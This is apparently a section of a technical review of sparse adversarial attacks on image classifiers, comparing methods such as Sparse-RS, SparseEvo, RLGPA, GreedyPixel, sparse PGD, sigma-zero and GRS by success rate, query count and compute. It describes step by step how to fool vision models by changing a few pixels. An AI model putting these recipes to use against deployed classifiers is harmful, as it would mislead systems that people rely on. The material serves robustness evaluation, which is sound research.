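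Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives attack success rates. The second-most successful attack was a version of PGD that limits how many pixels it changes and estimates the gradient from queries.

| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 97.6% | 49.1% |
| VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 68.1% |
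| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 59.4% |

These were the best results for a black-box pixel attack in 2022, and fifty pixels are only 0.1% of the image. The success rate varied by less than one percentage point over ten runs with different random numbers. However, few earlier black-box attacks could handle images of this size, and Croce and colleagues had to adapt some of the attacks they compared against. At k = 150, the attack succeeded on half of the images on VGG-16 within 25 queries, so a random scattering of 150 brightly coloured pixels is nearly enough to fool that network.

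Targeted attacks are harder, but Sparse-RS reached the chosen wrong class on 98.2% of images for VGG-16 and 95.6% for ResNet-50 when it could change 150 pixels and make ten times as many queries. It can also limit the number of colour values it changes, instead of the number of pixels, by treating the image as greyscale with three times as many pixels. VGG-16 kept 7.2% robust accuracy when the attack could change 50 colour values, compared with 1.8% when it could change 50 whole pixels.

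BruSLeAttack (2024) also relies on the model's scores, but it uses Bayesian search to estimate from earlier queries which pixels are worth trying next. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own attack, allowing it up to 20,000 queries. BruSLeAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model on 98.7% of images by changing 10 pixels, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 98.0% by changing 50. Sparse-RS was allowed half as many queries for its 94.6%, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

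### Label-only attacks: restoring the original image

All of these methods need the model's scores. The change in iteration 1 of the trace above was worth keeping because it lowered the margin from 1.4 to 0.9. The predicted label stayed the same, so an attacker who sees only labels could not have told that the change helped.

Label-only sparse attacks therefore start from an image that the model already mislabels and restore original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. In a targeted attack, the starting image can be any picture that the model assigns to the chosen class. Every query is now useful, because the label shows whether the changes just undone were needed to keep the label wrong.

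Schott and colleagues introduced the first such attack, Pointwise, in 2019. It greedily tests one restoration after another and keeps each one that leaves the label wrong. The order of the tests can affect how many pixels stay changed. Suppose three changed pixels, A, B and C, remain, and the model errs if A is changed or if B and C both are. If the attack tests A first, it restores A, because B and C keep the label wrong, but it can then restore neither B nor C. If it tests B first, it can restore B and then C, leaving only A changed.

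Schott and colleagues used Pointwise to test two MNIST classifiers they had designed to resist several kinds of attack. When the attack could change up to 12 pixels, the models' robust accuracy was 69% and 77%. Croce and colleagues later ran Sparse-RS on 100 test images with the same pixel budget and reduced robust accuracy to 45% and 49%. The Pointwise results had overstated the models' robustness, partly because Pointwise had little information to work with.

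SparseEvo, the attack by Vo and colleagues, replaces the greedy order with an evolutionary search. Each candidate is a string with one digit per pixel, where one means the pixel takes its colour from the starting image and zero means it keeps its original colour. In each round, the attack mixes the best candidate with two others, switches a random fraction of the ones to zero, and queries the model on the result. The new candidate replaces the worst one if the model still mislabels it and it contains less of the starting image. In one example, copying 78 pixels from a photograph of a street sign was enough to make the model label a traffic light as a street sign.

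The string does not encode colour, which makes the search smaller but also limits what SparseEvo can find. If an adversarial example needs a red pixel where the starting image is grey, SparseEvo cannot find it from that start. The basic form of Pointwise has the same limitation.

Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than Pointwise for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) reran both methods in *RLGPA* and also found SparseEvo better for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries and at most 5% of the image changed, SparseEvo reached the chosen class for 95% of images and Pointwise for 11%. For untargeted attacks with 500 queries, Pointwise did better, succeeding on 96% of images compared with 86% for SparseEvo. Pointwise, the greedy method, is therefore still effective on small images when the attacker will accept any wrong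 label.

SparseEvo was also the first label-only sparse attack tested on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Transformers therefore process a changed pixel differently from convolutional networks, so one might expect their robustness to differ. Zhou and colleagues ran SparseEvo and their own attack, RLGPA, on a transformer (ViT) and a convolutional ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet photographs for each kind of attack. The table gives success rates at two limits on the share of the image that an attack may change.

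| Attack | ResNet-50, 0.1% | ViT, 0.1% | ResNet-50, 0.5% | ViT, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo, any wrong label | 21.5% | 30.0% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| RLGPA, any wrong label | 89.0% | 63.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| SparseEvo, chosen label | 0.5% | 0.5% | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| RLGPA, chosen label | 3.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% |

The transformer looks weaker than the ResNet in SparseEvo's untargeted results but stronger in its targeted results at 0.5%. RLGPA, the stronger attack, reverses the untargeted ranking: it breaks the ResNet more often in every row where the two networks differ, most clearly at 0.1%. SparseEvo's failures on the ResNet therefore reflect the attack's limits more than the network's robustness. These figures give no good reason to call either type of network more robust to sparse changes.

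RLGPA restores changed values in groups. Large groups save queries early, when most of the changes are unnecessary, but later a large group nearly always contains a change that the attack needs. A small neural network therefore chooses among seven ways of forming and ordering the groups, and what it learns on one image carries over to the next. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1% of the values changed, RLGPA reached the chosen class for 61% of images, compared with 25% for SparseEvo and none for Pointwise.

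That lead needs qualifying because RLGPA counts single colour values, whereas SparseEvo as published switches whole pixels. At the same percentage, RLGPA may therefore change up to three times as many pixels. The learning also contributes less than the name (reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack) suggests. In a test of the attack's parts, the full version succeeded on 59% of images. A version that followed a fixed rule, always testing first the values that were easiest to restore earlier in the same attack, succeeded on 57%. Forming the groups only once, at the start, cut the success rate to 21%. The attack's success seems to depend mostly on remembering past restorations and regrouping the remaining values.

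*SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only sparse attacks to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. It organises its search around the classes in the model's output.

### GreedyPixel: an order taken from a substitute model

None of the attacks described so far needs a substitute model, which is a model that the attacker owns and can compute gradients for. Croce and colleagues treat access to a substitute model as a more permissive threat model than theirs, since the attacker must first obtain a model that resembles the target.

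GreedyPixel uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first. It computes the gradient of the substitute's margin, adds up the absolute values of the gradient for the three colour channels at each pixel, and sorts the pixels from the largest total to the smallest. At each pixel in turn, it tries eight colour changes on the target, one for each combination of raising or lowering red, green and blue by the full amount allowed. It keeps the best of the eight if that change lowers the target's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel as it was. The attack stops as soon as the target's label is wrong. Because every change is tested on the target, a poor substitute can waste queries but can't make the attack accept a change that doesn't lower the target's margin.

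With no limit on how far a colour may move, the eight changes produce the same corner colours that CornerSearch uses. But CornerSearch tests every pixel on the original image before combining any changes, while GreedyPixel tests each pixel on top of the changes it has already made.

Wang and colleagues report that GreedyPixel succeeded on 100% of images against the undefended CIFAR-10 model and 99.9% against ResNet-50, slightly more than BruSLeAttack in the same tests. But BruSLeAttack could change at most 10 and 50 pixels in the two tests, while GreedyPixel was limited only by its 20,000 queries, which allow up to 2,500 pixels on an ImageNet photograph. GreedyPixel used an average of 318 queries for CIFAR-10 and 980 for ResNet-50, so at eight queries per pixel it visited about 40 and 120 pixels. The results show that GreedyPixel almost always finds a fairly sparse adversarial example, but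 not how often it would succeed if limited to 10 or 50 pixels.

GreedyPixel changed more pixels than BruSLeAttack, but its changes were often harder to see. Wang and colleagues asked 30 people which altered images they could not tell from the originals. For ImageNet, 20 of GreedyPixel's 50 images passed, compared with two of BruSLeAttack's. Wang and colleagues credit their adversarially trained substitute model, because its gradients steer the changes towards edges and textures and away from plain backgrounds.

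The substitute helps the attack but isn't essential to it. In another test, Wang and colleagues limited every colour change to 4/255 and replaced the substitute's pixel order with a random one. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on every image but needed 11% more queries. On ImageNet, where 20,000 queries cover only a twentieth of the pixels, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 54.9%. Taking the order from the target's own gradients, which makes the attack white-box, raised the success rate to 86.1%.

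## Is a sparse black-box test cheap?

GreedyPixel attacked more images successfully when it had the target model's gradients, which an evaluator who owns the model can usually compute. A sparse black-box test also takes far more computing time than a basic gradient attack. The common argument that testing without gradients is less demanding holds for access to the model and often for the work of setting up the attack.

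### Access and set-up

A gradient attack needs the model's weights, and every step from the image to the loss must be differentiable. Sparse-RS needs only scores, so the same code runs on a commercial service that returns scores, a decision tree, a quantised model (one that stores rounded numbers to save memory) or a system that compresses each image before classifying it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction for changing the image unless the evaluator replaces the rounding with a smooth substitute.

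Models without gradients still need testing. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, note that decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines also have adversarial examples. Kotyan and Vargas favour black-box tests because they can compare neural networks with entirely different kinds of classifier, and Su and colleagues point out that their attack would work on non-differentiable networks. But both groups attacked only neural networks, so their results don't show how well the search works on other models. Sparse-RS could work poorly on a decision tree, because the tree checks only a few input values for each prediction. Most swaps would leave the margin unchanged, and Sparse-RS would reject them.

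Gradients can be impractical to compute even for someone who has the weights. The two MNIST classifiers by Schott and colleagues repeat 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times for every prediction. Backpropagating through all these steps takes too much compute, so Croce and colleagues tested the classifiers only with black-box attacks.

Sparse-RS is also fairly easy to set up. It has a single free number, which controls the size of the swaps, but the choice of that number still matters. Croce and colleagues set it to 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.1 for targeted ones, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses 0.8 and a different loss for robust models. AutoAttack needs no tuning for an ordinary network with available weights, so Sparse-RS saves little or no effort in that case.

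Sparse-RS can't be used on a service that returns only labels. The evaluator can instead use a label-only attack such as SparseEvo, or build a substitute model. As Mahmood and Rathbun describe the original substitute method, the attacker needs part of the training data. The attacker queries the target to label this data, trains a new classifier on those labels, and attacks that classifier with gradients. The resulting images may not fool the target.

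Square Attack changes the whole image and needs the same access as Sparse-RS, so the access required doesn't depend on the attack being sparse. Sparsity can make the search smaller, however. Kotyan and Vargas ran differential evolution under both sparse and L-infinity budgets. For one pixel, they kept the one-pixel attack's 400 candidates over 100 generations, or about 40,000 evaluations. For an L-infinity budget, where the search has to set all 3,072 values, they used 3,072 candidates, or about 307,000 evaluations. With a second evolutionary method, CMA-ES, they allowed about 40,000 evaluations in both cases, so the reduction depends on the optimiser.

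### Compute for one image

Comparing attacks by query count alone puts black-box attacks at a disadvantage, because a gradient step needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* follows earlier work in counting a backward pass as two forward passes, so a PGD step counts as three forward passes and a Sparse-RS query as one. The table gives the most compute each attack can use per image at settings from published evaluations. It includes sparse PGD, a gradient attack for pixel budgets, and Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), an ensemble that runs two versions of sparse PGD and then Sparse-RS.

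| Attack | Setting | Forward-pass units per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20 steps | 60 |
| PGD | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 6,000 |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 queries | 10,000 |
| CornerSearch | CIFAR-10 | more than 17,000 |
| Sparse PGD | 10,000 steps | 30,000 |
| One-pixel attack | 400 candidates, 100 generations | about 40,000 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 10,000 steps or queries per member | up to 70,000 |
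| CornerSearch | ImageNet | about 600,000 |

Sparse-RS can take about 170 times as much compute as PGD with 20 steps, and the one-pixel attack more than 600 times as much. Su and colleagues report lower averages for the one-pixel attack, between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations depending on the network, because the search stops early when it succeeds. But their success rates on Kaggle's images come from nine targeted runs per image, one for each wrong class, which can take up to 360,000 evaluations in total at the full setting.

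However, PGD with 20 steps is a weak standard that few evaluators would rely on alone, so AutoAttack is the fairer comparison. Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack on 30 models under the usual L-infinity budgets and found that it averaged between 183 and 6,691 queries per image. They count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. If every backward pass has its own forward pass, 6,691 queries come to at most about 10,000 units.

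The average number of passes is lowest for a model with 0% robust accuracy and highest for one with 67.8%, and it rises almost linearly with robust accuracy in between. This trend implies that AutoAttack uses about 200 passes on an image that its first attack breaks and nearly 10,000 on an image that none of its four attacks breaks. With its usual limit, Sparse-RS uses 10,000 passes on an image it fails to break. A sparse black-box test therefore takes about as much computation as the standard L-infinity test.

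(A unit is also only as cheap as the model. One query to Schott and colleagues' classifiers sets off all 50,000 of their internal steps, and Croce and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries with five restarts.)

### Where the queries go

Sparse-RS stops as soon as it succeeds, so the number of queries it uses depends heavily on the model. The table shows its query counts on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues counted each failed image as using the full limit of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The last column follows from their success rates.

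| Network and goal | Pixels changed | Images broken | Mean queries | Median queries | Share spent on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 | 0% |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 | 0% |
| VGG-16, any wrong label | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 | 33% |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 | 46% |
| VGG-16, chosen label | 150 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 | 18% |
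| ResNet-50, chosen label | 150 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 | 30% |

The untargeted attacks on these undefended networks need few queries, but the mean query counts are still several times the medians because a few difficult images take most of the queries. At k = 50 on ResNet-50, the 5.4% of images on which the attack failed used nearly half of all queries.

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images, and Sparse-RS breaks 950 of them with an average of 171 queries each, or about 162,000 in total. The other 50 images use 10,000 queries each, or 500,000 in total. Those 5% of the images account for about three quarters of all queries, and they raise the average over the 1,000 images to 662, even though a typical image needs far fewer.

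A robust model takes many more queries to test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS left 61.4% of test images unbroken at k = 20 on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sparse attacks. With 1,000 test images, the unbroken images alone would take over six million queries, more than nine times the total in the invented case. A query budget set using an undefended model will therefore be much too small for a defended one.

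Averaging queries over only the images an attack breaks can also make a weak attack look efficient. When Croce and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 at k = 150 with a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries, the attack averaged 4,263 queries per image. It used nearly all of them on the 40.6% of images it failed to break. The images it did break were easier and took only about 340 queries on average, slightly fewer than the 359 that Sparse-RS averaged over all images. A useful report of query counts therefore gives the query limit, success rate and median, and specifies whether the mean includes failures.

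### Time on a GPU

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports timings for these attacks on a single NVIDIA L40 GPU. The table gives seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 steps or queries per attack. Its third column of timings is for the paper's own attack, a random search that uses gradients to choose its swaps.

| Model | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Gradient-guided search | All three sAA members |
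|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, k = 5 | 117 | 292 | 138 | 527 |
| Trained for L-infinity, k = 20 | 172 | 277 | 166 | 622 |
| Trained for L2, k = 20 | 138 | 423 | 139 | 699 |

All of these tests take little time in absolute terms. Sparse-RS tested 1,000 images in about five to seven minutes, and the whole ensemble needed less than twelve. The ensemble times are on the high side because they include running every attack on every image. In normal use, later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to break.

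Surprisingly, Sparse-RS took between 1.6 and 3.1 times as long as sparse PGD, although by the unit count it should need only a third as much computation per step. Croce and colleagues had written that forward passes dominate its running time. That may well hold for large ImageNet networks, but on small networks with a fast GPU, a forward pass takes so little time that drawing and applying the swaps probably matters too. The timings compare particular implementations, so a more efficient version of Sparse-RS might narrow the gap.

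Sparse-RS also has to make its queries in order, because each swap starts from the best set found so far. In batches of 500, 1,000 images take two runs of up to 10,000 steps each. A total of 277 seconds over 20,000 steps is about 14 milliseconds a step. Each batch runs until the attack has either succeeded or reached the limit on every image, so succeeding early on most images saves many queries but much less time.

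The same queries are most expensive on a closed service. If each call cost a tenth of a cent, the invented test above would cost about $660. If each answer took a fifth of a second, attacking one surviving image would take 33 minutes, although the evaluator could attack many images at once. The provider might also limit the number of calls. Black-box access is still most valuable here, because the gradient-guided search needs gradients that the service withholds.

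### What a lower query limit does

Stopping an attack early saves queries but makes the model look more robust than it is. At k = 50 on ResNet-50, Sparse-RS needed 150 queries to break half of the images. Stopping there would have counted about half of the attacked images as robust, but the full run left only 5.4% unbroken. The targeted attacks need even more queries. After 20,000 queries, about 10% of images on VGG-16 and 20% on ResNet-50 were still not classified as the chosen class. After 100,000 queries, those figures were 1.8% and 4.4%.

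Even 10,000 steps may not be enough for a robust model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes runs of an earlier version of its gradient-guided search with 23,000 steps instead of 10,000. The longer search lowered robust accuracy from 5.8% to 5.2% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at k = 5, and from 58.0% to 55.3% on the model trained against sparse attacks. Using the same step limit for every model can therefore overstate robust accuracy more for the robust models.

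Sparse-RS scales its schedule of swap sizes to the query limit. With a limit of 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, it makes the first reductions in swap size ten times sooner, after 5, 20 and 50 queries. A short run therefore searches differently from the first tenth of a long run, and it can occasionally find an adversarial example for an image on which the long run fails.

A small query limit can still be enough to reject a model. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles so that each larger one extends a smaller one, which means that more queries can only lower the robustness estimate. In one comparison, a model's curve after 4,000 queries was already below a rival's curve after 12,000, so they could reject the weaker model and skip its remaining 8,000 queries per image. Similarly, in a sparse test with a fixed pass mark, the evaluator can stop once the attack has broken too many images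 for the model to pass.

For an accurate result, it is better to attack fewer images than to lower the query limit. In the invented case, attacking 500 images instead of 1,000 halves the total number of queries and makes the result less precise, but doesn't bias it. Halving the query limit reduces the total by only about 40%, and any error it adds will almost always make the model look more robust than it is.

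## On the same sparse budget, do outputs or gradients find more failures?

A fair comparison gives both kinds of attack the same images and the same L0 budget, counted in the same unit. The attack that leaves the lower robust accuracy then gives the better estimate of robustness. Under an L-infinity budget, gradient attacks usually find more failures. On a typical robust model, Square Attack left robust accuracy about seven points higher than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack did. Under a pixel budget, the more effective attack varies by model and sometimes by the number of pixels.

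### A pixel flip is one large jump

The straight-line prediction behind FGSM and PGD, each slope multiplied by the distance its value moves, is accurate over short distances and can be badly wrong over long ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error for a change to one pixel. If pixel i moves by v, the true change in the margin is Δm, and g_i holds the slopes at that pixel, then

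$$\big|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

The term in angle brackets is the predicted change. C is the number of colour channels (3 for a colour image), and λ_i is the fastest rate at which the slopes can change as the pixel's colour moves. If the pixel could move by only 8/255, the middle term would be about 1,000 times smaller than for a full flip from black to white.

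Suppose that brightening a black pixel in a greyscale image by t gives a margin of 1 − 2t + 3t². The initial slope is −2, so the gradient predicts that turning the pixel white will lower the margin to −1, a misclassification. The true margin would be 2, so the model would become more confident in the right answer. The gradient is much more accurate for a shift of 8/255, where it predicts a margin of 0.937 and the true margin is 0.940.

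A dense change also has a larger predicted gain relative to its possible error. Suppose that all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image have slopes of the same size, s. Flipping one pixel moves three values by 1 each, for a predicted gain of 3s. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the right direction gives a predicted gain of about 96s. The two changes have almost the same L2 size, so with the same λ either prediction could be wrong by about 1.5λ. Relative to the predicted gain, that error is about 32 times larger for the single pixel. This factor is only a guide, because λ for a whole image can be larger than λ for one pixel, and a sparse attacker would look for pixels with steep slopes. PGD also splits the dense change into steps and computes a new gradient before each one. A step of 2/255 has a predicted gain of about 24s and a possible error below 0.1λ.

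A sparse attack can change a pixel's colour gradually, but it has to switch from one pixel to another in a single step because the L0 set is not convex.

The bound allows large errors but doesn't prove that they occur, and the paper does not estimate λ. It does measure how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding a pixel to a partly finished attack. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and true change in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. Adding the pixels with the highest predicted gain can even weaken the attack. On one robust ImageNet network, the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.020.

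### Three gradient attacks for a sparse budget

PGD0, the attack that Croce and Hein introduced alongside CornerSearch, adapts PGD in the most direct way. It moves all the values along the gradient and clips them to the valid range. It then keeps the k pixels whose changes are largest and restores the rest to their original colours. (The exact ranking subtracts whatever the clipping removed.)

That projection can keep the search on the wrong pixel. Suppose k = 1 and pixel A has already changed by 0.30. The next step adds 0.05 to A and 0.20 to B, because the slope at B is four times as steep. A's total change is now 0.35, so PGD0 keeps it and resets B to its original value. B's change restarts from zero at every step, so B is never selected. Larger steps help, and the official settings use very large ones. Before clipping, a step changes the values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.15 on average, about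 five times the usual L-infinity budget.

PGD0 took little compute and did fairly well. On an MNIST model trained to resist L2 changes, it left 34.0% robust accuracy at k = 15, compared with 55.4% for CornerSearch. But CornerSearch was stronger on a CIFAR-10 model trained in the same way, leaving 13.8% at k = 10 compared with 25.4% for PGD0. Sparse-RS later beat both attacks. Croce and colleagues found that at k = 50 on ImageNet, Sparse-RS left 1.8% robust accuracy on VGG-16 and 4.2% on ResNet-50, while PGD0 left 13.0% and 18.8%. Sparse-RS also outperformed every other white-box attack they tried, and they concluded that the L0 set does not suit continuous optimisation.

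That conclusion held for the gradient attacks of the time. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, found a better way to use gradients by splitting the change into two parts:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, and m is a mask that selects which pixels to change. Each pixel has a score, and the mask is 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and 0 elsewhere. The symbol between p and m means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each step of sparse PGD then does the following.

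1. Move the colour changes by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, as L-infinity PGD does, and clip them to the valid range. At the usual step size of 0.25, a colour can cross its whole range in four steps.
2. Move the scores along their own gradient and rebuild the mask from the k highest.
3. If the model still answers correctly and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, replace all the scores with random ones.

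The scores solve the problem PGD0 had with pixel B, because B's score can rise over several steps until it overtakes A's. But the gradient for a score depends on the slope at that pixel multiplied by the stored colour change, which is the same straight-line prediction that the bound shows may be inaccurate. Sparse PGD also accepts every step, even if the loss doesn't improve.

The attack has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the k pixels in use, while the unprojected version updates all pixels, so a pixel already has a prepared colour when its score brings it into the mask. Neither version is better on every model, so Zhong and Liu combined them with Sparse-RS in Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), now the standard evaluation for pixel budgets. It runs the unprojected version, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps and only on images not yet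 broken. Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's adaptive steps, momentum and DLR loss because they brought no improvement under an L0 budget.

The third attack, σ-zero, looks for the fewest changes that fool the model. A count of changed values has no useful gradient, because it stays the same until a value returns exactly to its original. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

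$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

σ-zero's smooth count treats a change of 0.5 as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack follows the gradient of a loss that adds this count, divided by the number of input values, to a penalty for correct answers. The smooth count alone would leave many tiny changes in place, so after each step the attack resets every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model is wrong, which removes more changes, and falls while the model is right. σ-zero keeps the sparsest adversarial example it finds.

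Cinà and colleagues gave σ-zero 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes equally. When the attacks could change 100 values per image on a robust ImageNet transformer, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, the better version of sparse PGD on 66.3% and Sparse-RS on 45.9%. They report that σ-zero did better in 17 of 18 configurations, although Sparse-RS led by 98.9% to 98.1% on one MNIST model at the smallest budget. Sparse-RS is usually given five times as many queries, so these results are mainly evidence about short searches.

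The unit of the budget matters too, because σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values. Under a pixel budget, changing a pixel's other two colours doesn't count as an extra change, but σ-zero still penalises it. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran σ-zero for 10,000 steps and counted pixels, the attack left 19% to 37% of images unbroken on the nine RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, while sAA left 5% to 14%. On ImageNet at k = 50, σ-zero still did better than Sparse-RS on four of five models.

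### Ten thousand steps each

In the same paper, Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse PGD ran for 10,000 steps or queries on up to 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for six of the paper's settings, and a lower number means a stronger attack. Zhong and Liu trained the sAT and sTRADES models on adversarial examples from sparse PGD. sTRADES uses a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on unaltered images.

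| Model | k | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet XCiT, a robust transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 |

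An evaluator who ran only sparse PGD on the sAT model would report more than twice the robust accuracy that Sparse-RS leaves. One who ran only Sparse-RS on the XCiT would overstate robust accuracy by at least ten points. Sparse-RS beat both versions of sparse PGD on ten of the paper's 18 main settings, and the better version of sparse PGD beat Sparse-RS on the other eight. Sparse PGD had the advantage of two attempts, which together use six times as much compute as one run of Sparse-RS.

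The result also depends on how many pixels the attack may change. Sparse-RS beat sparse PGD on four of the five ImageNet models at k = 20, on two at k = 50 and on none at k = 100. A likely reason, according to Zhong and Liu, is that a small budget leaves fewer sets of pixels to search, which suits a method that picks pixels at random. Their results on photographs of traffic signs fit this explanation. With 600 changed pixels, an ordinarily trained network kept 18.0% robust accuracy against Sparse-RS and 0.3% against sparse PGD.

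Gradients also do better in short searches. Below about 1,000 steps, sparse PGD found many more failures than Sparse-RS on most of the models Zhong and Liu tested, and below 100 steps Sparse-RS found very little. They could therefore use sparse PGD for adversarial training, which allows only about 20 steps per image. When they trained a model with 20-step Sparse-RS instead, it had hardly any robustness.

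On CIFAR-10, how well the gradient ranks the pixels already in use predicts which attack will win. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the rank correlation between the gradient's ranking and each pixel's true contribution to the attack. It was at least 0.36 on all five models where sparse PGD won and at most 0.25 on all seven where Sparse-RS won. On sAT and sTRADES it was negative, so the gradient tended to rank more useful pixels below less useful ones. The correlation does not predict the winner on ImageNet, where it was about 0.64 on all four robust models and each attack won on two.

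### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to choose pixels and then tests the choice. Sparse-RS also tests each pixel swap but chooses pixels without the gradient, while Sparse PGD uses the gradient but does not test its choice.

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours, and compute the margin and its gradient.
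2. Draw some of these pixels to restore, favouring those that the gradient rates as contributing least. Draw the same number of new pixels, favouring those with the largest predicted gain.
3. Set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. Run the model on the result. If the true margin has fallen, keep the swap and use the new gradient. If not, return to the previous set, and don't propose the same pixels again until a swap succeeds.

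GRS follows the gradient closely only where the gradient proved reliable. The sign at a single pixel was fairly good: on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, it picked the best of the eight corner colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The ranking of new pixels was poor, so GRS follows it loosely. It draws each pixel with a probability proportional to

$$e^{z/T}$$

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. T controls how strongly the ranking counts. For new pixels T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above the average is only 2.7 times as likely as an average one. For pixels to restore T is 1, and the same lead makes a pixel 55 times as likely. Using T = 1 for new pixels as well raised the robust accuracy that GRS left on two ImageNet models from 7.4% and 7.8% to 13.0% and 11.0%, because the search kept returning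 to a few steep pixels that didn't work.

On 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS matched or beat the best single member of sAA, and either beat the whole ensemble or came within one point of it. GRS was significantly stronger than sAA on eight settings, level on nine and weaker on one. It needs three units of compute per step, while the three members of sAA need up to seven in total.

GRS also beat Sparse-RS by 1.8 to 13.9 points on ImageNet at k = 50. Some of that lead may come from compute, since 10,000 steps of GRS take as much compute as 30,000 queries. GRS does not make the other attacks redundant. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, it broke 455 images that sAA missed, but sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. On sTRADES, robust accuracy was 58.0% under GRS, 61.3% under sAA, and 56.3% when an image counted as broken if either attack broke it.

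The paper removed one part of GRS at a time to find out which matters most. Removing the test in step 4, so that every swap was accepted, weakened GRS by far the most.

| Model | k | GRS | GRS accepting every swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 20 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
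| ImageNet XCiT | 50 | 26.4 | 43.7 |

Robust accuracy rose by 9.1 to 29.2 points across all the models in this test. In a closely related version of GRS, choosing colours at random instead of by the gradient's sign weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

GRS draws its swaps at random, so without the test it keeps throwing away good pixels. Sparse PGD changes its mask more gradually, and it left 30.5% on the XCiT, well below the 43.7% for GRS without the test. The large figures therefore don't show how much sparse PGD loses by accepting every step.

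A toy calculation in the paper shows why testing each swap matters so much. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and an attack that may change 20 pixels succeeds once at least 10 of them are helpful. A search that picks pixels blindly and accepts every step has, at each step, a chance of at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

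or about one in 70 million. Now let the blind search keep a swap only if it lowers the margin, as in the earlier calculation for Sparse-RS. The first improvement takes about 20 swaps on average and the tenth about 45, and all ten together take about 300.

Neither search in this example uses a gradient, so comparing 300 steps with 70 million measures only the value of the test, not the speed of GRS. The comparison also assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount regardless of the other pixels. This is a fair approximation for single swaps, since on the networks in the paper, the effect of a swap had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the effects of its two halves.

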